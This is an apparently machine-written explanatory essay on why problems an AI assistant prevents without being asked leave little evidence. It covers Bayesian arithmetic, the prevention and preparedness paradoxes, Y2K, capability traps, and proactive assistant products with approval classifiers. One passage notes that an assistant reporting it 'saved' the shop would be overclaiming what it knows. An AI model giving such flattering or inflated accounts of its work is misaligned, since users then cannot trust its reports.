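# Why Problems an AI Assistant Prevents Unasked Go Unnoticed, and Whether Reporting Them Helps

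## What it means for an assistant to prevent a problem unasked

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as reading mail, filling in forms, editing files and running commands on a server. Assistants mostly do what their users ask, but during 2026 several companies launched assistants that also monitor a user's accounts and act on their own initiative, sometimes to prevent problems. Doctors, engineers and disaster planners already know that when prevention works, nothing happens, so the person who benefits can see what the precaution required but not what it prevented.

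For example, the owner of a small online shop might give an assistant access to the web server to keep the product pages up to date. One evening, while changing some prices, the assistant finds that the site's certificate will expire at midnight. A web certificate is a file that lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the real site and encrypt the connection. Once it expires, browsers show a full-page warning in place of the shop, and many customers leave. The owner has never mentioned certificates and has gone to bed. The assistant requests a new one, installs it and reloads the server, and in the morning the shop is online as usual.

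The renewal is an *unasked action*, meaning something an assistant does without being asked to do that specific thing. It is unasked whether the owner had allowed the assistant to look after the server in general or had never thought about it, because she did not request this renewal.

Whether the renewal prevented anything depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the assistant had not acted. Many hosting companies renew certificates automatically. If the shop's host was going to do so at eleven that night, the assistant's work prevented nothing. If the host's automatic renewal had broken and nobody had noticed, the assistant kept the shop from going down at midnight.

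### The four cases

The assistant either acts or does not, and the problem either was coming or was not.

| | The certificate would have expired | The host would have renewed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant renews it** | Averted problem: shop online | Needless intervention: shop online |
| **The assistant does nothing** | Outage: browsers turn customers away | No problem and no action: shop online |

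An *averted problem* is a harm that did not happen but would have if the assistant had not acted. A *needless intervention* is an unasked action against a problem that would not have happened even without it. The owner sees the same thing in both cases, so a single term, *uneventful intervention*, covers any unasked action after which nothing goes wrong.

Only one of the four cells contains an event that the owner would notice, and in that cell the assistant did nothing. If she knows about the renewal, she can rule out the bottom row, but she still cannot tell which column she is in. Suppose she knows a little about her host and puts the chance that the certificate would otherwise have expired at 30 percent. Finding the shop online should not change that estimate, because a renewal that works keeps the shop online whether or not the host would have stepped in. Repetition does not help either,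 since a hundred renewals followed by a hundred mornings without an outage are consistent with the assistant having averted any number of outages from zero to a hundred.

The host's settings could settle the matter if they show whether an automatic renewal was due and whether the last one had failed. But the owner has to check them, and she has little reason to after a night when nothing went wrong. A certificate is also an unusually easy case, because anyone can read the expiry date in the file. If an assistant moves a meeting because the user's train looks likely to run late, or holds back an invoice that looks fraudulent, there may be no date or log to check.

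The table covers only renewals that work. A botched installation can itself take the shop offline, and the owner will quickly find out and know whom to blame. Even a clean installation can leave a small charge or an unfamiliar line in the server log. These drawbacks can occur in both cells of the top row, but the benefit occurs in only one, and the owner can't see it there.

### Acting silently, acting and reporting, warning

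How much the owner learns depends on what else the assistant does. If it renews the certificate and tells her nothing, the *notice rate*, the share of averted problems that the user learns were averted, will be close to zero. She might see the new expiry date months later and assume that the host renewed the certificate.

If the assistant renews the certificate and then reports it, the wording matters. It could write that the certificate was due to expire at midnight and is now valid for another three months. The owner can check the renewal and both dates, which tell her which row of the table she is in. If the assistant writes that it saved her shop from an outage, it also claims to know the column, which is what would have happened if it had done nothing. Unless it looked into the host's renewal schedule, it has no better grounds for that claim than she has.

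The assistant can also warn her and leave the certificate alone. This protects her less, since a warning that arrives while she is asleep prevents nothing, but it can give her better evidence. If she ignores the warning, she learns whether the danger was real by seeing whether the shop goes down. If the assistant renews the certificate, nobody can observe what the old certificate and the host would have done. The same is true if she heeds the warning, though she at least knew of the danger beforehand and made the decision herself.

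Many products take a middle course, in which the assistant prepares the action and waits for approval. The prepared action serves only as a warning until the user approves it, and after that it is no longer unasked.

### Two paradoxes and a complaint

Writers on prevention have several easily confused names for this kind of trouble. The names mean different things, and the differences matter for what a report from an assistant could fix.

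The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the *prevention paradox* in a 1981 article on cardiovascular disease. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) defined it again as a measure doing a whole population a great deal of good while offering "little to each participating individual". His figures from the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project show how this happens. Over five years, 4 percent of the men in the project had a heart attack. Screening could identify a group at much higher risk, men with both risk factors and signs of ischemia (a poor blood supply to the heart), and 22 percent of them had one. But this group made up only 2 percent of the men and accounted for only 12 percent of the heart attacks. A program that aims to prevent most heart attacks therefore has to reach a great many men who would not have had one.

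To extend Rose's arithmetic, suppose a change of diet halved every man's risk. Among a million men, it would prevent 20,000 heart attacks over the five years. About two men in every hundred would avoid a heart attack, but nobody could tell which two. The other ninety-eight would have changed what they ate without benefiting in that time.

In this example, the benefit to the population is large but the expected benefit to each man is small, and a man who thinks his own benefit is small is right. The University of Cambridge's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* likewise describes the puzzle as a policy that is "brilliant for the population" and of marginal use to any one person in it. It also raises the harder question of whether an individual's risk is an independent quantity that could be measured like blood pressure. The same doubt applies to the shop owner's 30 percent.

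If the renewal averted an outage at a single shop, the owner got all of a large benefit, so there is no prevention paradox. The paradox appears when an assistant routinely makes such fixes for a million users, most of whom would have had no trouble. Rose's caution about small risks then applies, because when each person stands to gain only a little, a rare side effect can cancel the gain. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications occurred in only about one person per thousand a year. A renewal script that breaks one server in a thousand could likewise do more harm than good if few of the renewals were needed.

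The *preparedness paradox* is the tendency to conclude that a danger was never serious because preparation kept the damage small. The Year 2000 computer problem is a common example. People who reason this way misjudge the danger itself, rather than anyone's share of the benefit. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes much the same thing in *The Prophet’s Paradox*: the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give him afterward. A critic of his work on pandemics had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an exaggerated disaster that never arrived. Tabarrok replies that it failed to arrive partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that reduced ozone-depleting substances. He adds that such success can erode trust and make the next precautions harder to carry out. The shop owner makes the same mistake if she reads that the assistant has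 renewed her certificate eight times, recalls no outage, concludes that certificates need no attention, and withdraws the permission.

Little damage after a lot of preparation can mean that the preparation worked or that the danger was never great. Saying that the owner has fallen for the preparedness paradox therefore assumes that the certificate would otherwise have expired, which no one can tell from a quiet morning.

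The plain complaint is that nobody gets credit for preventing problems that never surfaced. The management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman put it in the title of a paper. *Credit* here means the rise in trust, gratitude or continued use that a helper gets for a good result. The complaint can hold even when the individual benefit is large and nobody has a false belief about the danger. An owner who was about to lose a weekend's sales gains a great deal from the renewal, but if she never hears of it, she thanks no one. Tabarrok's best-known case, the captain of the Titanic, fits this complaint better than it fits the ozone layer, because the captain would probably have received little credit for steering clear of the iceberg. Rose also made the complaint, writing that "Grateful patients are few in preventive medicine" in the paragraph right after the one that defines his paradox,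 which may have encouraged readers to merge the two ideas.

A report from the assistant can help with the missing credit, because the owner learns of a renewal she would not otherwise have heard about. It helps with the preparedness paradox only if it includes evidence that the danger was real. It does not help with the prevention paradox, because reporting a small individual benefit does not make it larger.

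### What proactive assistants do in late 2026

In the certificate case, most consumer assistants on the market in December 2026 would probably message the owner instead of renewing the certificate. Their makers say these products check things without being asked but mostly wait for approval before changing anything.

The plainest example is Claude Duet, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced on October 21 as a research preview for paying subscribers in the United States. Duet monitors the apps a user has connected, sends a short brief each morning, and messages during the day only when something needs attention. It "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", and a classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked ones, has to approve what it does. Anthropic describes the classifier as the safeguard that keeps Claude from taking steps the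 user did not ask for. Duet is therefore designed to guard against unrequested actions, including those that might have helped.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented Dots on September 29, 2026 as "always-on agents". Dots treat reading information differently from changing it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that the background research a dot starts by itself uses read-only tools. Users can add rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and jobs such as changing a password always stay with the user. Several of the uses described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, resemble the certificate example. In one, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the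 store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. With the same announcement, OpenAI made Dots available on the cheaper Plus plan and turned them on by default for enterprise customers, whose administrators had to switch them on at launch.

Meta's Muse has more room to act, within limits that the user sets. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". The ideas are only suggestions. Once a person has shared a goal, however, Muse helps to plan it and then "advances the work on its own", which can include filling out forms and negotiating, according to a company statement quoted in Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) adds that Muse goes ahead once the user has authorized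 the job, and that a separate agent called Sentinel helps to stop it from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Someone who asks Muse to set up a business has requested a result and left many of the steps open, and some of those steps will be precautions that the user never thought of.

The startup Instinct relies on nudges. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, gives it part of the credit for starting the current wave and notes that it pinged users from the beginning to tell them what it could do for them. Siegler, an investor and blogger who has tested Muse and Dots, reports getting useful pings every day, some as simple as a reminder to answer a message by the deadline stated in it. An assistant that sends such a reminder warns the user without acting, and may have prevented a small problem. He also thinks people will get annoyed and switch off assistants that ping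 too often. His account is one enthusiast's impression, but he reports that many early adopters already let their agents do certain tasks automatically in the background, which the companies' pages don't mention.

Coding agents are the most similar to the shop's assistant. A developer gives an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code a task, and the agent edits files and runs commands to complete it. While working, it has many chances to fix nearby problems that nobody mentioned. Claude Code has the same classifier as Duet, which guards against steps outside the request. But the agent can make a repair without asking if the developer's permissions allow it.

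Rose observed that doctors are, "quite rightly", uncomfortable about intervening where nobody asked for their help, and want a special justification before advising someone who was getting on all right without them. The approval steps in these products impose a similar restraint on the assistant. They also affect what users notice, because the owner learns about the expiring certificate from the request for approval, before anyone has dealt with it. When she grants a standing permission to avoid being interrupted, she also loses that advance notice and has to rely on what the assistant reports afterward.

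## Why a prevented problem leaves so little evidence

A shop owner who has given her assistant standing permission to act will eventually ask whether the assistant deserves it. She cannot tell which of its uneventful interventions averted a problem. A long run of them is evidence in favor of the assistant overall, but so weak that she would need dozens to make up for one visible mistake.

### How much one uneventful intervention is worth

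Bayes' rule describes how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, give it in a simple form that uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because it was equally likely either way.

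Suppose assistants come in two kinds. With a good one, 80 percent of interventions address problems that really are coming, and 1 percent visibly break something. With a poor one, only 20 percent address real problems, and 5 percent visibly break something. These figures are invented, but the conclusion is much the same for any figures in which visible failures are rare. The owner starts out thinking her assistant is equally likely to be either kind.

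She would see an uneventful intervention 99 percent of the time with a good assistant and 95 percent of the time with a poor one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so seeing one uneventful intervention should raise her confidence that the assistant is good from 50 percent to 51. A visible failure is five times as likely with a poor assistant (0.05/0.01), so if the first intervention takes the shop offline, her confidence should fall from 50 percent to 17.

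Likelihood ratios from separate interventions multiply, so it takes about 39 uneventful interventions to reach a factor of 5 and offset the evidence from one failure. A good assistant has roughly a one-in-three chance of breaking something over that many interventions.

Even the small gain of 1.04 comes entirely from the difference between breaking things 1 percent and 5 percent of the time, not from prevention. The good assistant also finds four times as many real problems, which is the main reason to want it, but the owner cannot see that difference. If both kinds of assistant broke something 1 percent of the time, the ratio would be exactly 1, and a thousand uneventful interventions would leave her at even odds.

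### What it is worth to know the outcome

Suppose that after each clean intervention the owner finds out whether the problem was really coming. For the certificate, the owner might find this in the host's renewal log. Without a log, the owner can at least estimate how often such problems occur by using a *holdout*, a randomly chosen set of cases in which the assistant does not act. If a clean intervention against a real problem always prevents it, and breakages are equally common whether or not the problem was real, the probabilities are as follows.

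| What the owner learns | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without confirmation** | | | |
| Uneventful intervention | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 for "good" |
| Visible failure | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 for "poor" |
| **With confirmation** | | | |
| Averted problem | 0.792 | 0.19 | 4.2 for "good" |
| Needless intervention | 0.198 | 0.76 | 3.8 for "poor" |
| Visible failure | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 for "poor" |

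One confirmed averted problem raises the owner's opinion of the assistant almost enough to offset a visible failure. But even a good assistant intervenes needlessly about one time in five, and each intervention confirmed as needless should lower that opinion almost as much as a confirmed averted problem raises it.

To see what confirmation is worth on balance, it helps to take logarithms, because the logarithms of ratios add where the ratios themselves multiply. In natural logarithms, an uneventful intervention is worth 0.041 in favor of "good" and a visible failure 1.61 against. If the assistant is in fact good, the average evidence per intervention without confirmation is

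0.99 × 0.041 − 0.01 × 1.61 ≈ 0.025

and with confirmation it is

0.792 × 1.43 − 0.198 × 1.35 − 0.01 × 1.61 ≈ 0.85

which is about 34 times as much. Suppose the owner wants odds of 20 to 1 that the assistant is good before she stops checking its work. That is about 3.0 in log units, so at the average rate she needs about 120 interventions without confirmation and about four with it. If the assistant intervenes once a week, she waits more than two years in one case and a month in the other.

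So a perfectly rational owner learns slowly, but on average she moves toward the right answer. Her odds shift toward "good" with a good assistant and toward "poor" with a poor one, somewhat faster, at about 0.041 per intervention. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty have modeled rational voters in a similar position. Bad luck can still mislead her. If a good assistant breaks something in its first week, she will put the chance that it is good at 17 percent and may sensibly withdraw its permission. She then gets no more evidence and never finds out that she was wrong.

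### Why people may do worse than the arithmetic

People and other animals often learn a rule more easily when the presence of something marks the right answer than when its absence does. Psychologists call this the *feature-positive effect*. Bayes' rule, by contrast, works the same way whether the evidence is something that happened or something that failed to happen.

Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury described the effect in pigeons in the late 1960s. *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature* (Looney and Griffin, 1978) summarizes one of their designs. A pigeon faced a lit key that it could peck, and on some trials a black dot also appeared. For one group of birds, the dot appeared only on trials that ended in food, so they had to learn to peck when they saw it. For the other group, the dot appeared only on trials without food, so they had to learn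 to peck when it was missing. The dot separated the two kinds of trial perfectly for both groups, but *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning* (Sainsbury, 1969) reports that only the birds with the dot on food trials learned to tell the displays apart.

One explanation is that a pigeon pecks at whatever best predicts food. When the dot marks food trials, food follows the dot every time but follows the lit key only half the time, so the bird pecks at the dot and stops pecking when there isn't one. When the dot marks trials without food, the lit key is the best predictor available. The key is lit on every trial, so the bird pecks on every trial. If so, the difficulty comes from how the experiment pairs its signals with food, and absence itself may be no harder to learn from than presence.

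Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, tested this by making appearance and disappearance equally good predictors of food. They kept a green key lit for the whole session, with no gaps between trials. For some pigeons a small white square appeared when food became available, and for others a square that was otherwise present disappeared. They measured the share of each bird's pecks made during the signal, where 0.5 meant it had learned nothing and 1 was perfect. When the signal took up a fifth of the session, all seven birds with the appearing square reached 0.9 by the fourth day, compared with one of seven with the disappearing square. When it took up half the session, seven of ten birds with the appearing square reached 0.9 by the tenth day, compared with two of ten with the disappearing square. Every group improved over the 20 days, so pigeons can learn from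 a disappearance, but they take longer.

In 1980 Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst reported the same effect in adult humans. They suggested that it may be an adaptation to a world where any particular thing is absent most of the time, so its presence is usually more informative. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (1986), McCann, Dykeman and colleagues gave adults cards with letters on them, where the clue was a matching pair on one side. People solved the task in significantly fewer trials when the matching pair marked the right answer than when its absence did. According to *Concepts*, a Tufts University classroom demonstration that uses pairs of numbers, most students find the rule within ten trials when a feature marks the correct choice, but almost none find it within twenty when the feature's absence marks it.

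The effect has exceptions. Looney and Griffin replaced the dot with a loud tone. When the tone sounded just before the key lit up, the usual effect appeared. Birds learned the difference in an average of 4.8 sessions if the tone signaled food and 8.6 if it signaled no food. When the tone and light came on together, the effect vanished. Birds for which the tone meant no food learned well, perhaps because they couldn't avoid hearing it while looking at the key, and birds for which it meant food hardly pecked the key. The evidence is thin, with only five birds in each group, but it suggests that an absence is easier to use when the missing thing would have been hard to ignore. A shop owner whose site used to go down every month might well notice when the outages stop.

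Unlike the owner, learners in these experiments get feedback. Food arrives or it doesn't, and students hear whether they chose correctly. After an uneventful night, the owner has to judge how strong the evidence from that night is without any such answer. Cherubini and colleagues studied that kind of judgment by giving 126 people in Milan 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards with letters printed on them. A table showed how many cards in each deck carried each letter. Participants were told that the experimenter had drawn a card from one deck at random, and they learned which letters were on it and which were missing. They then had to say which deck it more likely came from, or that both were equally likely.

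In every problem, the letters on the card pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other. Across all the problems, both sets carried about the same amount of information, so an unbiased judge should do equally well whichever set was stronger. In the first of three studies, participants got about 65% of problems right when the letters on the card pointed to the correct deck, and about 33% when the missing letters did, which is no better than guessing among three answers. The third study's tables showed only how many cards lacked each letter, which should have made the missing letters easier to use, but the gap remained, at about 60% against 25%.

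Other evidence shows that people can reason well from absence in some settings. *Missing the dog* cites a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead in which physicians showed no significant tendency to underrate absent symptoms, although the researchers warned that absent symptoms might have been correlated with present ones that the physicians noticed. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) describes two experiments in which people decided whether missing data were a coincidence or part of a pattern, much as a simple Bayesian model predicts. The card problems are also abstract, and each participant saw only one card per problem, whereas an owner can build up an impression over months.

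Still, even a moderate bias would matter, because each uneventful intervention provides so little evidence. With the figures above, uneventful cases add an average of 0.041 log units per intervention to the evidence in favor of a good assistant, and occasional failures subtract 0.016. An owner who weighs both correctly slowly learns that the assistant is good. But if she gives failures their full weight and uneventful cases less than about 40 percent of theirs, the average turns negative, and the longer a good assistant works for her, the surer she becomes that it is a poor one. The card experiments don't show whether real users undercount uneventful cases by that much.

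### The Year 2000 computer problem

The Year 2000 problem shows how hard it can be to judge prevention, even when thousands of organizations attempt it at once. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years checking and rewriting code. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, puts the cost at as much as $500 billion worldwide. In the first hour of 2000, the worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

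Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, but the quiet New Year that followed is weak evidence of whether the money was well spent. After so many repairs, a quiet New Year was about equally likely whether the danger had been serious or slight. Quiggin, an Australian economist, notes that people who argued for full repairs ran little risk of looking foolish, because they could always credit the repairs for the absence of trouble.

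His own argument rests on places that did much less. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate nonessential embassy staff from some countries. Nothing much happened in any of these places. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few problems.

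These places resemble the cases in which the assistant does nothing, so we can use them to check whether the danger was real. Italy's quiet would have been very unlikely if the danger was serious and only local repairs could remove it, so it is strong evidence against that view. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Year 2000 compliance was wasted, though he grants that it prevented some minor problems and had some side benefits. He thinks most organizations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest as they failed. He had argued in the Australian press in 1999 that the danger was overstated, so his view was not only hindsight.

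He also thinks the evidence was available before 2000. Gartner, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35 percent of Year 2000 failures would happen during 1999, as companies began to process dates in 2000. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. There were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a case study of the US Air Force, gives a reason to be careful with that step. It describes the Year 2000 problem as several different problems. Databases and applications could fail whenever they handled a date on the other side of the century, which could happen years before 2000. Chips and operating systems, which keep track of the current time, could fail when 1999 turned into 2000. A calm 1999 was therefore good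 evidence about accounting software but much weaker evidence about clocks. Quiggin argues separately that a machine with a built-in clock, such as an elevator, would already have failed the first time somebody changed its battery if it depended critically on the right date.

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, replied to the sceptics in its final report. One of its replies was that failures happened but people fixed them quickly and told nobody. Surveys before the new year had found that over 70 percent of companies had already experienced Year 2000 glitches, almost all of them unknown to the public. Quiggin answers that this supports his case, because it means companies could fix such problems after they appeared. He is largely right about small firms. But the surveys also show that news reports are a poor measure of how many failures occurred,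 and his comparison between countries depends on such reports.

Another reply is that the countries that did little relied less on computers. That may be true of very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, if the usual account of the problem is right, countries with older systems should have suffered more.

The most serious reply is that these countries benefited from work done elsewhere. Quiggin objects that work done elsewhere could not have helped much if, as officials insisted, someone had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't rely on other countries' work if doing so was effective. His objection weakens the case for checking each device, but it has less force against repairing widely sold software. If an American company corrected its accounting program and shipped the new version to Milan, an Italian office that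 did nothing was still protected, so its lack of problems in January is not evidence of what would have happened without repairs. Nor can everyone rely on work done elsewhere, since somebody has to make the correction first.

Some material in the National Research Council study strengthens this reply, though the study doesn't discuss Quiggin's comparison. It credits governments, international bodies and multinational companies with an important part in the repairs' success, and it cites a 2002 review by Mussington that stressed sharing information across borders. It also explains why waiting for failures could be risky in linked systems. If one system's maintainers change how it writes dates, a second system that reads those dates can break even though nobody has changed it.

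Other parts of the study support Quiggin. Air Force staff told the researchers that fear of legal liability had led people to act on almost any risk anyone could mention. One base included its traffic lights and the railroad crossing outside its main gate in its inventory of things to check. A member of the Air Mobility Command's headquarters said that "political pressure is why we spent our time looking at everything" when they should have focused on what was important.

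The two works make a good case that much of the checking was excessive, especially of embedded devices and in small firms that could have made do with quick repairs. They don't establish how much damage the work on large, shared systems prevented. Quiggin's conclusion that most of the money was wasted depends on how much went to each kind of work, which neither source gives.

To find out whether the repairs prevented failures, someone would have had to compare organizations that ran the same software and depended on it equally but differed in how much they repaired. The comparison would have needed to count failures that staff fixed within the hour as well as those that reached the news, and to separate organizations that had received corrected software from their suppliers from those that had not. Randomly choosing which noncritical systems to leave unrepaired would have been better still,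 because organizations that expected trouble probably repaired more. For a single system, engineers could have set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and watched what happened.

Very little of this happened. Australia's official account of its program was a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits. The US General Accounting Office did review the American effort in 2000, and one of its main recommendations was to use the new capabilities against other computer risks. In 1998 the National Research Council team planned a before-and-after study, partly to learn from Year 2000 breakdowns how linked systems might fail under attack, but too few breakdowns occurred. The team thinks the lack of catastrophe also discouraged other researchers, because once people had labeled the episode "a nonevent or a hoax", little seemed left to explain.

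## How organizations come to neglect prevention

Governments and companies paid for the Year 2000 repairs partly because the problem had a date. Most preventive work, such as servicing machines, training staff and documenting code, has no deadline, and it competes every week with work that shows results within the week. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) model how even people who know the value of preventive work come to neglect it. They first developed the model from two improvement programs at a large American carmaker, and they drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil.

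### Working harder and working smarter

The model starts from a simple product:

performance = time spent working × capability

In a factory, the first term is labor hours per day and the second is usable units per labor hour. Capability is a *stock*, a quantity that builds up and drains away over time. Improvement work and maintenance add to it after a delay, which is a few months for simple machinery and several years for complex work such as product development. Wear and outdated procedures constantly reduce it. An extra hour of work therefore adds one hour's output, while an hour of improvement can raise the output of every hour that follows.

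In the companies Repenning and Sterman studied, performance nearly always fell short of managers' targets. Managers can press people to work more, which closes the gap at once (the *work harder* loop), or to improve the process, which closes it later if the improvement succeeds (the *work smarter* loop). People under pressure to produce first give up breaks and evenings. When those run out, they skip maintenance, training and documentation to free more hours (the *shortcuts* loop). Output rises again, and the shortcut seems harmless because a machine that misses a service rarely breaks the next day.

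Each of these loops narrows the gap, at least for a time. The *reinvestment* loop instead amplifies any existing trend in capability. If capability is rising, the team meets its target with hours to spare and can use them for further improvement. If capability is falling, the gap widens, the pressure grows, the team moves more hours out of upkeep, and capability falls further. Repenning and Sterman call this downward spiral the *capability trap*. Firefighting, or repairing problems after they break out, takes up the time that would have gone to preventing the next ones.

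In an invented example, a team works 40 hours a week, with 30 on output and 10 on upkeep, which is just enough upkeep to hold its capability steady. When the team moves all 10 upkeep hours to output, its capability decays by 4 percent a week.

| | Hours on output | Capability | Output, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the change** | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| **Immediately after** | 40 | 100% | 133% |
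| **End of week 4** | 40 | 85% | 113% |
| **End of week 7** | 40 | 75% | 100% |
| **End of week 8** | 40 | 72% | 96% |
| **If upkeep then resumes** | 30 | 72% | 72% |

Output rises by a third at once, and the change looks like a success for seven weeks. In week 8 output drops below its old level, and by week 15 the team has produced less in total than if it had changed nothing. The change is also hard to undo, as the last row shows. Restoring the upkeep immediately cuts output from 96 percent to 72 percent, so anyone who judges by the next month's figures will conclude that upkeep is bad for output. If capability recovers at the same 4 percent rate, regaining half the loss takes about 17 weeks.

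### Why managers learn the wrong lesson

Unlike the shop owner with the renewed certificate, who never finds out what would have happened otherwise, an organization that neglects upkeep eventually sees things break. But they break months later, on somebody else's shift, and people look for causes close to the event. A manager who sees an operator turning out defective parts will probably blame the operator, although the cause may be a poor maintenance procedure or a bad training program. Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*, the habit of blaming people's character for what their situation produces.

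Pressuring the operator then seems to confirm the diagnosis. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers need six more productive hours per person per week and decide that people are slacking. Their staff cut two hours of breaks and web surfing and take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and credit it all to harder work, overstating the real effect by a factor of three. Repenning and Sterman call this a *self-confirming attribution error*.

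Workers help keep this neglect of prevention going by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each hid known defects and hoped someone else's would come out first. When managers discover the shortcuts, they take them as proof that the staff need closer watching.

The pattern lasts because a company that depends on rescues promotes the people who carry them out, and they in turn favor people like themselves. One project leader said that his company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that he had risen that way himself. An engineer at an auto company made the remark that gave the paper its title.

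The most detailed evidence is in Repenning and Sterman (2002), *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, which compares the carmaker's two programs through 64 interviews with 56 people. One program sped up manufacturing and succeeded. The other aimed to raise product development throughput by 50 percent in two years and missed most of its objectives. Managers blamed the engineers' "Wild West culture", while engineers described thirteen-hour days and no time to learn the new tools. The same executive led both programs, so his style is unlikely to explain the difference, but it might be partly because product development improves more slowly than a production line. The researchers also deliberately picked a dramatic success and a dramatic failure, and relied mostly on participants' memories, so the comparison can suggest how the trap works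 but not how common it is.

### Two companies that got out

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, while its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. The model explains how higher spending can accompany lower uptime. When a plant has to cut costs, it can't stop repairing critical equipment, so it cuts planned maintenance. Breakdowns then increase, mechanics move to repairs, and planned maintenance shrinks again.

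A team under Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game. Players who skimped on maintenance kept costs low for a while but then saw uptime fall, while those who planned it saw costs rise first and fall later. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the program, the average time between pump failures rose 12 percent with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell 20 percent. At 23 comparable plants that didn't adopt it, the time between failures rose only 5 percent with each doubling, and costs rose 7 percent. This is the best evidence in the 2001 paper because it includes a comparison group, though plants that joined early may have been better run already.

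A member of the team predicted that "as soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away". Cost cuts did soon weaken the program, but they applied to the whole company, so they don't show that anyone had decided maintenance no longer mattered.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30 percent in the first six months, but the managers had seen the same rise in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and yearly failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 eliminating the burning of surplus butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do it for eight years. BP, which had announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, sold it in 1998 for $215 million. Lima had no comparison group, and the closure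 announcement had led some of the discouraged employees to leave, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the game.

### When neglect is harmless and when it is fatal

If the trap worked the same way everywhere, companies that skimp on the future would all be failing, and they aren't. Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, cite a survey in which 78 percent of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. They also cite several accounting studies in which firms that meet earnings targets do better than others. To reconcile this with the trap, they wrote the bathtub as an equation:

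change in capability = improvement effort × its productivity − capability ÷ its average lifetime

The simulated managers shift effort toward revenue whenever revenue falls below what investors expect. Capability always recovers if they shift effort cautiously, but shifting it aggressively creates a *tipping threshold*. The firm recovers from a bad year unless it falls below this threshold, where each shift toward revenue erodes capability enough to force another. In one pair of simulations, the same firm recovers from a 25 percent revenue shock but collapses after a 30 percent shock.

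So moderate neglect can do little harm, and it can even be useful if investors value steady earnings. The danger is that a manager can't tell from the results how close the firm is to the threshold. She trims training in her first downturn, meets her target and wins praise, so she cuts deeper in the next one. Successful competitors may also mislead her. Among the simulated firms, the most aggressive survivors have smooth revenue and above-average returns because the unlucky ones have already failed.

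In *Capability erosion dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software organizations that worked in similar settings but ended up with very different capabilities. They found that an organization can get into trouble even when nobody is short-sighted. Managers look for the right workload by adding a little at a time and seeing whether the team copes. But each release later brings bugs to fix and customers to support, and by the time that work arrives, the managers have already added too much. Rahmandad and Repenning call this the *adaptation trap*. Rahmandad's earlier paper on the same mechanism, *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, describes two products at one large company. One started well and then ran into delays and quality problems, while the other came out on time and worked.

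These studies extend the original model more than they test it. The simulations show that delays and reasonable-looking decisions are enough to produce the histories the researchers observed. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need records of upkeep and output from many teams, including teams not chosen for their success or failure.

### Reliability as a "dynamic non-event"

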